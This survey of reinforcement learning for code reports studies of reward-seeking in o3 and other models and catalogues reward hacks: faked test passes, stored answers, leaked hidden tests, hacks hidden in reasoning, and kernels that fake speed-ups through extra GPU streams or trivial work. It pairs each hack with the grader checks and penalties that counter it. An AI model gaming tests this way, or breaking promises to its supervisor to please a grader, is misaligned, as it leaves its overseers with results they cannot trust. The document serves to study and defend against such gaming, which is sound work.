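A policy can repeat a rewarded trick without any concept of a grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking more narrowly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles and memos. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. A reward-seeking model should change its behavior to match the grader's supposed preference.

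They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Training specifically on hacking had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

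Comparing opposite beliefs in the same model gives stronger evidence than a few quotations from a model's reasoning. But the evidence covers only the tasks tested, and the released o3 had further training. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same approach on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and didn't find the effect. This training can therefore produce reward-seeking, but doesn't always do so.

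More varied training might even encourage models to seek reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model score well in every environment, while a trick that exploits one environment is useless in others. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a mathematical toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test the prediction on real training runs, but it doesn't by itself show that a given model seeks reward.

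### What reduces hacking, and at what cost?

Hiding the tests is the simplest protection, because a policy can't store answers it has never seen, but it also removes information that honest attempts could use for debugging. Information about hidden tests can still leak. In a METR evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract such information. Returning less detail after each submission would limit these leaks but also make the feedback less helpful.

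Grading in a fresh sandbox with the original test files undoes any changes the policy made to them, but it doesn't stop the submitted program from interfering while the tests run. Hu and colleagues trained four models with a common Python test tool that loads the policy's files and runs its code, and all four learned to fake passes. A stricter grader ran the solution in a separate process and compared the answers itself. This blocked the three tricks they studied, but not programs that stored the test answers. The stricter grader can also reject programs for unrelated reasons, and a grader built for single functions won't work on a repository whose tests depend on the test tool.

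Removing later commits from the repository and blocking the network make agents less successful at looking up existing fixes, but Ludwig and colleagues found that agents tried almost as often without a network. Agents can also reconstruct a fix from memory, which no sandbox can prevent. New tasks avoid this problem until their solutions become public, but they take more work to create. The restrictions can also break tests that need the network or the project's history.

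Held-out tests, which are never used to compute the reward, help detect hacks. In Hu and colleagues' runs where the prompt described hacks, the pass rate under the training grader rose while the pass rate under the strict grader stayed near zero. Such a gap may indicate hacking, but a program with an honest mistake can also pass one set of tests and fail another. Drawing different tests from a large pool each time makes stored answers less likely to earn reward, but it doesn't stop a program that makes every test appear to pass.

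Developers can also have a model review suspicious passes. The reviewer has to check the code, because the written reasoning often leaves out the hack. In Hu and colleagues' runs with synthetic documents, the reasoning hid or disguised about 30% of the Qwen models' hacks and nearly all of those by Llama and Gemma. Reviewers blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when shown that the program had passed. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, which would be false negatives in training.

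Lowering the reward for detected hacks can discourage them. Khalifa and colleagues gave hacks a reward of 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, compared with 1 for a real solution and 0 for a failure. All three penalties reduced hacking on the arithmetic task to below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. But a hack still earned more than a failure. Suppose a group of eight contains two real solutions, four hacks and two failures. Lowering the hack reward from 1 to 0.25 changes each hack's advantage from +0.58 to −0.33. If the group instead has four hacks and four failures, each hack's advantage is +1 with or without the penalty, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Giving detected hacks no reward would avoid this. Both approaches require a check that recognizes the hack. Comparing files was enough for Countdown-Code, but it wouldn't reveal stored answers or a retrieved patch.

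Removing the hacks from the imitation data worked even better. Hacking stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the policy solved about 78% of problems without hacking, the best result of any method in the study. Removing them requires an accurate check of every example, which is easy for arithmetic but not for repository patches. It also can't stop a model that discovers hacks by itself.

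Instructions are easy to add, but their effect can fade or backfire during training. Telling already trained models to work independently greatly reduced shortcuts in Ludwig and colleagues' evaluation. In Hu and colleagues' training runs, prohibitions only delayed and reduced hacking. In Countdown-Code, a strict prohibition stopped most of the hacking, but honest success fell to zero.

Inoculation prompts aim to limit what the policy learns from the hacks it performs during training. Khalifa and colleagues told the policy to exploit the loophole during training, then removed the instruction. This nearly eliminated hacking at test time, but honest performance dropped early in training and recovered only partly. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit in their models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct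 until a particular context triggers it, so an evaluation without that context would miss it.

Jose and Stastny tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model then spoke more favorably of hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to hack, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents.

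## How is a program's speed turned into a reward?

A program's speed is usually measured by its speed-up, which is the running time of a baseline program divided by that of the new one. If the baseline takes 10 seconds and the new program takes 5, the speed-up is 2. A test score reaches its maximum when a program passes every test, but however fast a program is, another may be faster, so the reward has to put a value on each improvement.

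A fast program is worthless if its output is wrong, so a program must be correct before its speed counts toward the reward. Otherwise, a program that prints NO without reading its input could earn a high reward. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, researchers at Meta tried four training setups that rewarded speed alone, and all four produced models that solved no problems.

### The baseline, the input and the machine

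The same program can have very different speed-ups depending on the baseline. PyTorch, a library for building neural networks, can run a calculation in eager mode, one operation after another, or through `torch.compile`, which first rewrites the calculation to make it faster. A new program may be faster than eager mode but slower than the compiled version.

The size of the input matters just as much. Suppose two correct programs for Backspace both work backwards from the ends of the strings. One keeps track of its position, while the other makes a shortened copy of the string each time it drops a letter. On "ababa", the difference is too small to measure. On a string of 100,000 letters, the second program may copy about 5 billion letters.

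Tests written to check correctness are often too small to show differences in speed. The original tests for Meta's contest problems took 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could decide which program looked faster. The team added larger tests from model-written generators and used a problem for timing only if its human solutions varied enough in running time. With the new tests, 48.2% of problems qualified, up from at most 3.8% with the original ones. This left 1,302 problems, 1,000 of them for training.

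The machine used for timing can distort the result even more. When the team timed programs on machines also running the training, an unchanged program's rank among human solutions moved by 41 percentage points on average. On a separate cluster that isolated each run, scores varied by about 3 points between repeated measurements.

### How to time a program

GPU code needs extra care. A kernel, in this context, is a small program that runs one operation on a GPU, and it may finish in a fraction of a millisecond. A sound measurement takes several steps:

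1. Check the outputs on fresh random inputs, so that a kernel can't return stored answers. Two correct kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently, so the checker has to allow a small numerical error. If this tolerance is too tight, it rejects correct kernels, and if it is too loose, it accepts kernels that skip part of the calculation.
2. Give the program exclusive use of the hardware. Huang and colleagues describe a mode of DeepSeek's sandbox platform that reserves a GPU for one container when performance matters, and another that lets several containers share it.
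3. Run the program a few times without timing it. The first runs may include one-time work such as loading code and reserving memory.
4. Clear the GPU's cache before each timed run, or use new data. Otherwise the program may find its input already in fast memory, which it wouldn't in normal use.
5. Wait for the GPU to finish before stopping the clock. The main processor hands work to the GPU and continues immediately, so a clock stopped too early measures only the handover.
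6. Repeat the measurement and take the median. If five runs take 10, 10, 11, 10 and 40 milliseconds because another process interrupted the last one, the mean is 16.2 but the median is 10.

Training systems follow these steps to different degrees. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) check each kernel on five random inputs, use warm-up runs, wait for the GPU to finish and average repeated measurements. They compile the code elsewhere and send only checking and timing jobs to a pool of 128 GPUs. In *RLPF*, Jing, Cui and colleagues (2026) time each program only once during training, which saves time but leaves more noise in the reward. For the final evaluation, they use the median of three runs.

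### How noise reverses a ranking

Suppose the baseline takes 200 milliseconds and two correct programs take 100 and 105. A timing error of 10% in opposite directions is enough to put them in the wrong order:

| Program | True time | True speed-up | Measured time | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 ms | 2.00 | 110 ms | 1.82 |
| B | 105 ms | 1.90 | 94.5 ms | 2.12 |

If these two programs were the whole group and the reward were the speed-up, GRPO would give A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1, the reverse of the correct values. The Meta team doesn't divide by the standard deviation, partly to keep a single timing fluctuation from having so much influence.

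Repeating the measurements helps if their errors are independent. If the errors are also normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10%, measuring each program once puts A and B in the wrong order about 37% of the time. Averaging five runs of each program reduces this to 22%, and averaging 25 runs reduces it to 4%.

But repeating runs doesn't help if the whole machine is slow for several minutes, because every run is then slow. The Meta team corrects for this in evaluation by timing human solutions alongside the new programs. Adjusting for changes in machine speed raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh timings from 0.54 to 0.96. During training, the team also discards attempts that are more than 30 update steps old, partly because the timing conditions may have changed since.

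### Three reward formulas

The simplest approach is to use the speed-up S itself. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, train a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs, and add a bonus for correctness:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.3 + S, & \text{if the kernel is correct,} \\ 0, & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari (2026), in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, take the logarithm, so that each doubling of speed adds the same amount, and set limits at both ends. For a correct program,

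$$R = \text{clip}(\log_2 S,\, -0.5,\, 4) - 0.5\,\text{cv},$$

where clip replaces values outside the limits with the nearest limit. The upper limit corresponds to a speed-up of 16. The last term penalizes programs whose running time varies, with cv equal to the standard deviation of the times divided by their mean. A program that doesn't compile gets −3, and one that fails some tests gets −2 times the share it fails. A separate model also adds a score based on features of the code, such as how it reads memory.

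CUDA Agent uses discrete levels:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1, & \text{if the kernel is wrong,} \\ 1, & \text{if it is correct but doesn't beat eager mode,} \\ 2, & \text{if it beats only eager mode,} \\ 3, & \text{if it beats both eager mode and torch.compile.} \end{cases}$$

To beat a baseline, a kernel must take over 5% less time, so small measurement errors rarely earn a higher level.

The table applies the three formulas to a group of four correct kernels. The speed-ups are relative to eager mode, and `torch.compile` is assumed to be 1.5 times as fast as eager mode. The logarithmic reward leaves out the variation penalty and the score for code features.

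| Speed-up | Raw speed-up plus 0.3 | Advantage | Limited logarithm | Advantage | Levels | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.1 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.94 | 1 | −1.51 |
| 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.58 | 0.26 | −0.58 | 2 | −0.30 |
| 2 | 2.3 | −0.55 | 1.00 | −0.14 | 3 | +0.90 |
| 50 | 50.3 | +1.73 | 4.00 | +1.66 | 3 | +0.90 |

When the reward is the raw speed-up, the outlier raises the group's mean so much that the kernel with a speed-up of 2 gets almost the same negative advantage as the kernel that is slower than the baseline. Without the outlier, the kernel with a speed-up of 2 would have an advantage of +1.34. The outlier's speed-up of 50 may also come from a measurement error or a trick, and training would then reinforce a kernel that deserves no reward.

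The logarithm weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. The levels remove it, at the price of treating speed-ups of 2 and 50 as equally good. (The advantages in the last column are what GRPO would give, but CUDA Agent uses PPO with a critic.)

In Kevin's training, an outlier score can also affect the rewards for earlier turns. The model revises each kernel over several turns, and the reward for each turn includes 0.4 times the next turn's score, 0.16 times the score after that, and so on. A score of 50.3 therefore adds about 20 to the previous turn's reward.

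The formula also determines how much risk is worthwhile. With Kevin's reward, a safe kernel that only matches the baseline earns 1.3. Trying for a 50-fold speed-up earns more on average if it succeeds more than 2.6% of the time. With CUDA Agent's levels, the safe kernel earns 1, and the attempt has to succeed more than half the time to do better.

The logarithmic formula has a different weakness in that it doesn't strictly require correctness. A program that fails one test in ten gets −0.2, while a correct program with a speed-up of 0.8 gets −0.32. Unless the score for code features changes the order, training would favor the incorrect program.

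### Raw speed-up against levels

Dai and colleagues tested their levels against a raw speed-up reward, which was the running time of `torch.compile` divided by the kernel's, or −1 for a wrong kernel. They evaluated both models on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programming:

| Reward | Correct | Faster than eager mode | Faster than `torch.compile` | Average speed-up over `torch.compile` |
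|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 90.4% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Levels | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The model trained with levels wrote much faster kernels, even though its reward stopped rising once a kernel was slightly faster than both baselines. Dai and colleagues attribute this to some operations being much easier to speed up than others, which makes the raw speed-up favor easy operations and outliers. But the two rewards differ in their upper limit, number of levels and baselines, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered, and a logarithm of the speed-up with limits might have worked as well.

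### Making contest programs faster

Reinforcement learning for speed also works on ordinary code, though early results were uneven. In *Afterburner*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B to revise Python programs repeatedly, using measured time and memory as feedback. The reward sums terms for format, correctness and efficiency. The efficiency term is tanh(g), where g is the share of time or memory saved. Halving the time gives 0.46, and the term can never exceed 0.76, so outliers have little effect.

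The untrained model solved 28% of the test problems, and the trained one solved 61.7% after ten rounds of revision, so correctness didn't fall. The share of problems on which the model's program was faster than every human solution rose from 0.67% to 8.00%, measured after eight rounds. But the share on which it was slower than every human solution also rose, from 0.33% to 7.33%. Solving more problems explains only part of this second increase, because these slowest programs also grew from about 1% of the correct programs to 12%.

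The Meta study required a single program without feedback and made correctness a strict condition. Its most successful reward ranks the program against human solutions on each large test and averages the ranks. The program gets the full reward only if it is correct and its average rank is in the fastest 30%. Otherwise it gets −1, like a wrong program. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B on 302 new problems. The last two columns count only programs that are correct and also rank in the fastest 50% or 30% of human solutions:

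| Training reward | Correct | Correct and in fastest 50% | Correct and in fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Correctness, with added tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| Correctness and raw running time, large tests | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Correct and in fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

The second row is the fairest baseline because it uses the improved tests. Rewarding raw running time produced slightly faster programs but fewer correct ones. The ranking reward doubled the share of programs in the fastest 30%, and the small drop in correctness is within the variation between runs. CWM, Meta's 32-billion-parameter model, showed the same pattern. Its share in the fastest 30% rose from 17.1% to 30.9%, while correctness fell from 71.5% to 70.2%.

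More detailed rewards worked less well. When correct programs received a reward between 0 and 1 based on their exact speed rank, only 12.7% of the 7B model's programs were both correct and in the fastest 30%. Coarse rewards may work better because they filter out timing noise. Giving separate rewards for speed and correctness lowered the share of correct programs to 35.8%, because fast but wrong programs still received some reward.

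Correctness fell slightly more on LiveCodeBench, where the team removed the time limits. CWM scored 56.4% after training on the original tests, 55.2% with the added tests and 53.9% with the ranking reward. On hard problems, the score fell from 29.8% with the original tests to 25.8% with the ranking reward. With ten attempts per problem, these two versions had almost equal overall scores (66.3% and 65.6%). When both solved a problem, the median correct program from the version trained with the ranking reward was faster in 82.9% of comparisons that weren't ties.

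Much of the improvement came from simple changes. A language model compared the fastest programs from the two versions of CWM. It attributed 47% of the classifiable differences to faster input and output in the speed-trained model's programs, and 34% to small savings such as tighter loops. In 13% of cases, the speed-trained model's program scaled better with input size. The fastest human solutions still beat the speed-trained model on 153 of 227 problems. Training for speed also led the models to leave out class wrappers and other structure that some testing tools need.

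Another option is to adjust a model after training. Zheng and colleagues took the difference in parameters between a model trained with loose tests and one trained with strict tests, then moved the strict model further away from the loose one along that direction. On 141 problems that both the strict and the adjusted model solved, the adjusted model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average. Moving the parameters further led to more wrong answers, and eventually to replies without usable code.

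### Measuring progress toward an expert's version

Ranking requires many human solutions, which most programming tasks don't have. Jing and colleagues need only a slow baseline and an expert's version. If these take $T_b$ and $T_r$ and the new program takes $T_c$, the main part of the reward is the share of the gap that the program closes:

$$\text{clip}\left(\frac{T_b - T_c}{T_b - T_r},\, 0,\, 1\right).$$

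Suppose the baseline takes 10 seconds, the expert's version takes 2 and the new program takes 4. The program closes 6 seconds of the 8-second gap, which earns it 0.75. It earns another 0.16 for beating the baseline, and would earn 0.10 more if it matched the expert. Every correct program gets at least 0.15, and a wrong one gets at most 0.10, depending on how far it ran. The formula makes scores comparable across tasks, but it magnifies noise when the gap is small. If the two reference times are 100 and 90 milliseconds, an error of 5 milliseconds can change the score by 0.5.

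They trained Qwen3-32B on 1,413 tasks in C, C++, CUDA, Go, Java and Python, and tested it on 306 tasks of other kinds:

| Training reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | At least as fast as expert | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.7% | 24.7% |
| Full reward | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |

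Rewarding speed didn't reduce correctness here either. Training on correctness alone produced most of the gain in correct programs, but 37% of its correct programs were no faster than the baseline, compared with 15% for the full reward. On a separate benchmark, the fully trained model's programs ran only 3.9% faster than the untrained model's on problems that both solved.

Each reward was tested in only one training run, and the results probably vary a lot between runs. Removing just the 0.10 bonus for matching the expert lowered the share of correct programs from 54.6% to 39.9%, a surprisingly large effect for such a small part of the reward.

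### Whole repositories

For existing software projects, there is better evidence of how far models fall short of experts than of how much training can help. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cites results from SWE-fficiency, a 2025 benchmark of performance improvements to real repositories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct patches 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the experts' speed-up.

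Training on such tasks would take more machine time, because each measurement may require running a large program several times on an otherwise idle machine. A repository also rarely has dozens of human solutions to rank against. But a merged pull request that improves performance provides both reference times for Jing and colleagues' formula, one from the old code and one from the gold patch.

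## What has training on speed achieved for GPU kernels?

GPU kernels suit speed rewards better than whole repositories, because a kernel is short, usually runs in milliseconds and has an obvious baseline in PyTorch. Training has made models much better at writing correct kernels. Speed gains are harder to judge, because some early results came from timing errors and many others depend on a weak baseline.

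A neural network is a long series of operations, such as matrix multiplications, and each operation runs as one or more kernels. Companies run the same kernels constantly to train and serve large models, so even a small speedup is valuable. Kernels often spend much of their time moving data. Suppose a network adds a constant to every number in a large array, replaces negative results with zero and then doubles them. In eager mode, PyTorch runs three kernels, and each one reads the array from the GPU's main memory and writes it back. A fused kernel can do all three steps in one pass, with a third of the memory traffic.

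Few programmers can write such kernels well. Baronio and colleagues note that an efficient version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, arrived two years after NVIDIA released its Hopper GPUs. Example kernels to imitate are also scarce. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, count 18,162 kernels in one collection, compared with 96 million Python samples in a large code dataset. Execution rewards need only a PyTorch program to compare the generated kernel against.

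### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, a benchmark from early 2025, is the usual test. Each task consists of a PyTorch program, and the model must write a faster replacement that gives the same outputs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, describe its three levels:

- Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication.
- Level 2 has 100 short sequences, such as a convolution followed by simpler steps, which a kernel can fuse.
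- Level 3 has 50 whole networks, such as the image classifier AlexNet.

A higher level isn't always harder. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that a Level 1 kernel often has to beat an operation that experts have already optimized heavily.

The main measure is the share of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast as the baseline. With N kernels and speed-ups $S_i$,

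$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\text{kernel } i \text{ is correct and } S_i > p].$$

Suppose four kernels have speed-ups of 0.9, 1.1, 1.5 and 5, but the last one gives wrong outputs. Then fast₁ is 50% and fast₁.₂ is 25%.

### Early results: Kevin and CUDA-L1

Baronio and colleagues made Kevin (July 2025) by training QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2, with four turns per attempt. They tested it on 100 other tasks, 80 of them new, with 16 attempts of eight turns each. The share of tasks with at least one correct kernel rose from 56% to 82%, and the average speed-up over eager mode rose from 0.53 to 1.10. OpenAI's o4-mini had an average speed-up of 0.78.

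The 1.10 is generous because it uses the fastest of 128 kernels for each task. Tasks with no correct kernel count as 0. With only one attempt per task, the average is 0.40. Even with all 128 kernels, Kevin beat eager mode on just 43% of the tasks.

CUDA-L1, also from July 2025, shows the model two earlier kernels and their speed-ups, and asks it to explain the difference before writing a better one. Li and colleagues report an average speed-up of 3.12 over eager mode and a median of 1.42. Training with ordinary GRPO, without the comparison, gave an average of 2.41. Dai and colleagues object that CUDA-L1 was trained on the same tasks it was scored on. Its result therefore shows how well the method can search for fast solutions to 250 known problems, but is little evidence of how well it would do on new ones.

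### Larger systems in 2026

Three projects from February 2026 used stronger models or more training tasks. Dr. Kernel writes in Triton, a language that resembles Python and is easier to use than CUDA. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen models to imitate 8,000 five-turn conversations in which GPT-5 wrote and revised kernels. They then used reinforcement learning with three turns per attempt. The table shows the share of Level 2 kernels that were correct and at least 1.2 times as fast as each baseline:

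| Model | Against eager mode | Against `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B, three turns | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| Dr. Kernel-14B, extra turns | 31.6% | Not reported |
| Dr. Kernel-14B, extra turns, best kernel from any turn | 47.8% | Not reported |

The 14-billion-parameter model was slightly behind the two larger ones with an equal number of turns, and passed them only with extra turns. On Level 3, it reached the 1.2-fold threshold for 1.2% of kernels, compared with 12% for GPT-5.

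CUDA Agent is a much larger effort. Dai and colleagues started with ByteDance's Seed1.6, which has 230 billion parameters, and trained it on 6,000 tasks. A language model made many of these by chaining up to five PyTorch operations. The agent can edit files, compile code and look for bottlenecks over 150 turns in training and 200 in evaluation. The competing models had the same tools. The first three columns of figures give the share of tasks on which the kernel was correct and faster than `torch.compile`:

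| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average speed-up over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.6, before training | 51% | 16% | 2% | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 76% | 52% | 1.42 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 69% | 50% | 1.46 |
| CUDA Agent | 97% | 100% | 90% | 2.11 |

The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures of 100%, 100% and 92%. The evaluation counts the fastest kernel from each attempt, which favors lucky measurements, but the competing models were scored the same way. These results are the best evidence that training on speed can greatly improve a strong model.

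In the third project, the company Makora fine-tuned GPT-5 to write Triton, using 1,000 problems. Tehrani and colleagues tested it on 264 tasks from an extended version of KernelBench, allowing one attempt at each. The share of kernels that were correct rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the share faster than `torch.compile` rose only from 14.8% to 21.8%. The average speed-up rose from 0.73 to 0.81, so the typical correct kernel was still slower than the compiler's output. The training reward put little weight on speed. Makora's full agent, which searches through many kernels, solved 97.4% of the tasks with an average speed-up of 2.12, but that figure reflects the search as well as the training.

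In July 2026, Mahmud and colleagues reported an average speed-up of 6.41, with 93% of kernels correct, for CUDAPerf, a version of Qwen3-32B trained on 1,013 PyTorch programs with up to five revisions. This is the highest average from a later trained model, but it is weak evidence of an advance over CUDA Agent. Their comparison reuses Kevin's published scores, which come from different tasks, and lists QwQ-32B's scores under Qwen3-32B's name. They also calculate speed-up by dividing a CPU running time by a GPU running time, so their baseline may be slower.

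Newer general models do well without such training if they can search. In *AlphaLab* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus had average speed-ups of 5.17 and 4.63 over compiled PyTorch. These averages cover only the 54 tasks that both agents solved, so they aren't comparable with CUDA Agent's 2.11. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

### Credit for a kernel that leads to a better one

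Writing a fast kernel usually takes several turns. In one example from Kevin's evaluation, the task was to combine a 3D convolution with three simple operations. The first kernel had a speed-up of 1.06, and the second didn't compile. The third changed the order of the loops and was slower than the baseline, but the fourth corrected the order and reached 1.19. On the seventh turn, the model hard-coded the size of the convolution's filter as a constant. The compiler could then simplify the loops, and the speed-up rose to 1.93.

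If each turn earned only its own score, training would discourage the slow third kernel, even though it led to the fourth. If every turn earned the attempt's best score, the kernel that didn't compile would get as much credit as the best one. Baronio and colleagues tried both and settled on adding later scores at a discount. The table applies their rule to the first four turns, with and without the discount:

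| Turn | Speed-up | Own score | Reward with Kevin's discount | Reward without a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.60 | 3.76 |
| 2 | Doesn't compile | 0 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.51 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.49 |

With the discount, the third turn gets slightly more reward than the fourth. Dr. Kernel doesn't discount later scores. This would favor early turns if it compared all turns together, so it compares each turn only with the same turn in other attempts. When Liu and colleagues removed the credit for later turns, the model's first kernels became substantially worse.

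They also leave each attempt out of the average it is compared with, as RLOO does, and found that this worked better than GRPO at every turn. With 16 attempts, the change makes each advantage only 7% larger, so a visible difference is surprising. The effect is larger at later turns when few attempts reach them.

Training Kevin over several turns helped only when the model could also revise its work during testing. With 128 separate one-turn attempts, Kevin's average speed-up was 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a version trained on single turns. With 16 attempts of eight turns each, Kevin averaged 1.10 and the single-turn version 0.85.

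CUDA Agent gives one reward at the end of an attempt and uses a critic to judge the earlier steps. Dai and colleagues had to train the critic on recorded attempts first. Without this, attempts became extremely long, and only 50.9% of the final kernels beat `torch.compile`. Training an early version of the system collapsed after 17 steps. The base model had seen so little CUDA code that it gave many necessary tokens tiny probabilities, so small rounding errors caused large swings in the updates. Having the model imitate its own successful attempts first kept training stable for at least 150 steps.

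### Why models settle for trivial kernels

A model can earn most of the reward by changing almost nothing. In one Level 2 task, Dr. Kernel wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left the rest to PyTorch. The new kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU time. Liu and colleagues call this lazy optimization. During training, the share of correct kernels that were at least as fast as eager mode kept rising, but the share that were at least 1.2 times as fast stopped rising after about 100 steps.

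The reward explains much of this. In Dr. Kernel's original formula, a correct kernel scores 1 plus its speed-up, with the speed-up capped at 3. A trivial kernel that matches PyTorch's speed therefore scores 2, and one that runs twice as fast scores 3. If a failed attempt scores 0, trying to double the speed has a higher expected reward than the trivial kernel only if it succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. On a hard task, the trivial kernel may also be the only correct one in its group, which gives it a large advantage.

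Liu and colleagues first tried to make training more stable, but this didn't raise the share of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast. They then added a reward term for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded training samples in which it was below 30%. In their example, a well-fused kernel accounted for 86% of GPU time. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of Level 2 kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after it.

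Baronio and colleagues use a stricter rule, which gives 0 to any program that calls PyTorch's standard neural network functions. This prevents lazy optimization, but it also rules out keeping PyTorch's highly tuned convolution and fusing only the steps around it, which a good engineer might do.

### Speed-ups that weren't real

CUDA-L1's kernels are on average 3.12 times as fast as PyTorch, according to the current version of the paper. They at first appeared to be 18 times as fast because of how KernelBench timed them. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 kernels had put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before that work finished. They then changed the environment to wait for every stream.

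An earlier case dates from February 2025, when the company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer. Dai and colleagues cite a user who tested one of its kernels, supposedly 150 times as fast as the baseline, and found it three times slower.

Developers have since found many other tricks:

| What the program did | A check that can catch it |
|---|---|
| Called PyTorch's own operation, directly or as a fallback when its kernel failed | Forbid those operations in the answer |
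| Defined a kernel but never ran it | Record which kernels actually run |
| Ran a kernel that only copied data or added zeros, or ignored the kernel's result | Have a language model review the code |
| Put the work on another stream | Wait for every stream before stopping the clock |
| Returned a placeholder and calculated the result only when the grader compared outputs | Require a finished array with its own memory |
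| Calculated part of the output and reused memory that still held the reference answer | Run the new kernel before the reference program |

Some of these tricks earn reward without making a program look fast. A program that calls PyTorch has a speed-up of about 1, but it earns the reward for correctness even though the model hasn't written a kernel. Small models are especially prone to this. The 7-billion-parameter model that Baronio and colleagues trained could rarely write a correct kernel, so hacks were often the only attempts that earned any reward.

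The checks complement each other. Tehrani and colleagues analyze the code to see whether the main program can reach a kernel. This misses a kernel behind a condition that is never true, so they also have GPT-5 review each program. Liu and colleagues record which kernels run, which catches a kernel that never runs but not one that only copies its input. Without their check, Dr. Kernel stopped improving after about 50 steps. When Li and colleagues measure a speed-up of more than threefold, they repeat the measurement on a second GPU. They also have a model examine sudden jumps in reward.

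### What the gains are worth

Reported speedups depend heavily on the baseline. In Dr. Kernel's evaluation, the share of Level 2 kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as the baseline fell by about nine-tenths when the baseline changed from eager mode to `torch.compile`. The drop was smaller on Level 1, where GPT-5's share fell from 16.5% to 8.0% and Dr. Kernel-14B's from 16.9% to 5%. Compiling takes one extra line of code, so a kernel that is faster than eager mode but not `torch.compile` has little practical value.

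Even a compiled baseline can contain an obvious inefficiency. One KernelBench program multiplies a full diagonal matrix, zeros included, by a second matrix. CUDA-L1's version multiplies each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry and runs 64 times as fast. The speedup is real, but a programmer could get most of it by rewriting one line of PyTorch. Cases like this explain why CUDA-L1's average speedup is more than twice its median.

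The averages are also calculated differently. Kevin uses an ordinary mean that counts failures as 0. CUDA Agent and Makora use the geometric mean of the speed-ups for correct kernels only. The geometric mean gives less weight to outliers. For speed-ups of 0.5 and 2, the ordinary mean is 1.25 and the geometric mean is 1.

KernelBench also tests each kernel with only one input size, as *Towards Feedback-to-Plan Decisions for Self-Evolving LLM Agents in CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) points out. A kernel tuned for that size may be slow, or even fail, on another. This is acceptable for a network whose input sizes never change, but a chatbot receives text of many lengths. Some of the original inputs were so small that launching a kernel took up much of the measured time, so Baronio and colleagues enlarged them.

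Kernels written for one GPU can also give speed-ups on similar hardware. Those that CUDA-L1 wrote for NVIDIA's A100 had median speed-ups of 1.18× to 1.34× on four other NVIDIA GPUs. However, a model that writes good kernels for one kind of chip may not do so for another. On Huawei's Ascend processors, Dr. Kernel-14B solved only 1 of the 100 Level 2 tasks, according to *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026). A model trained for those processors solved 35, but none of its Level 3 kernels ran faster than eager mode.

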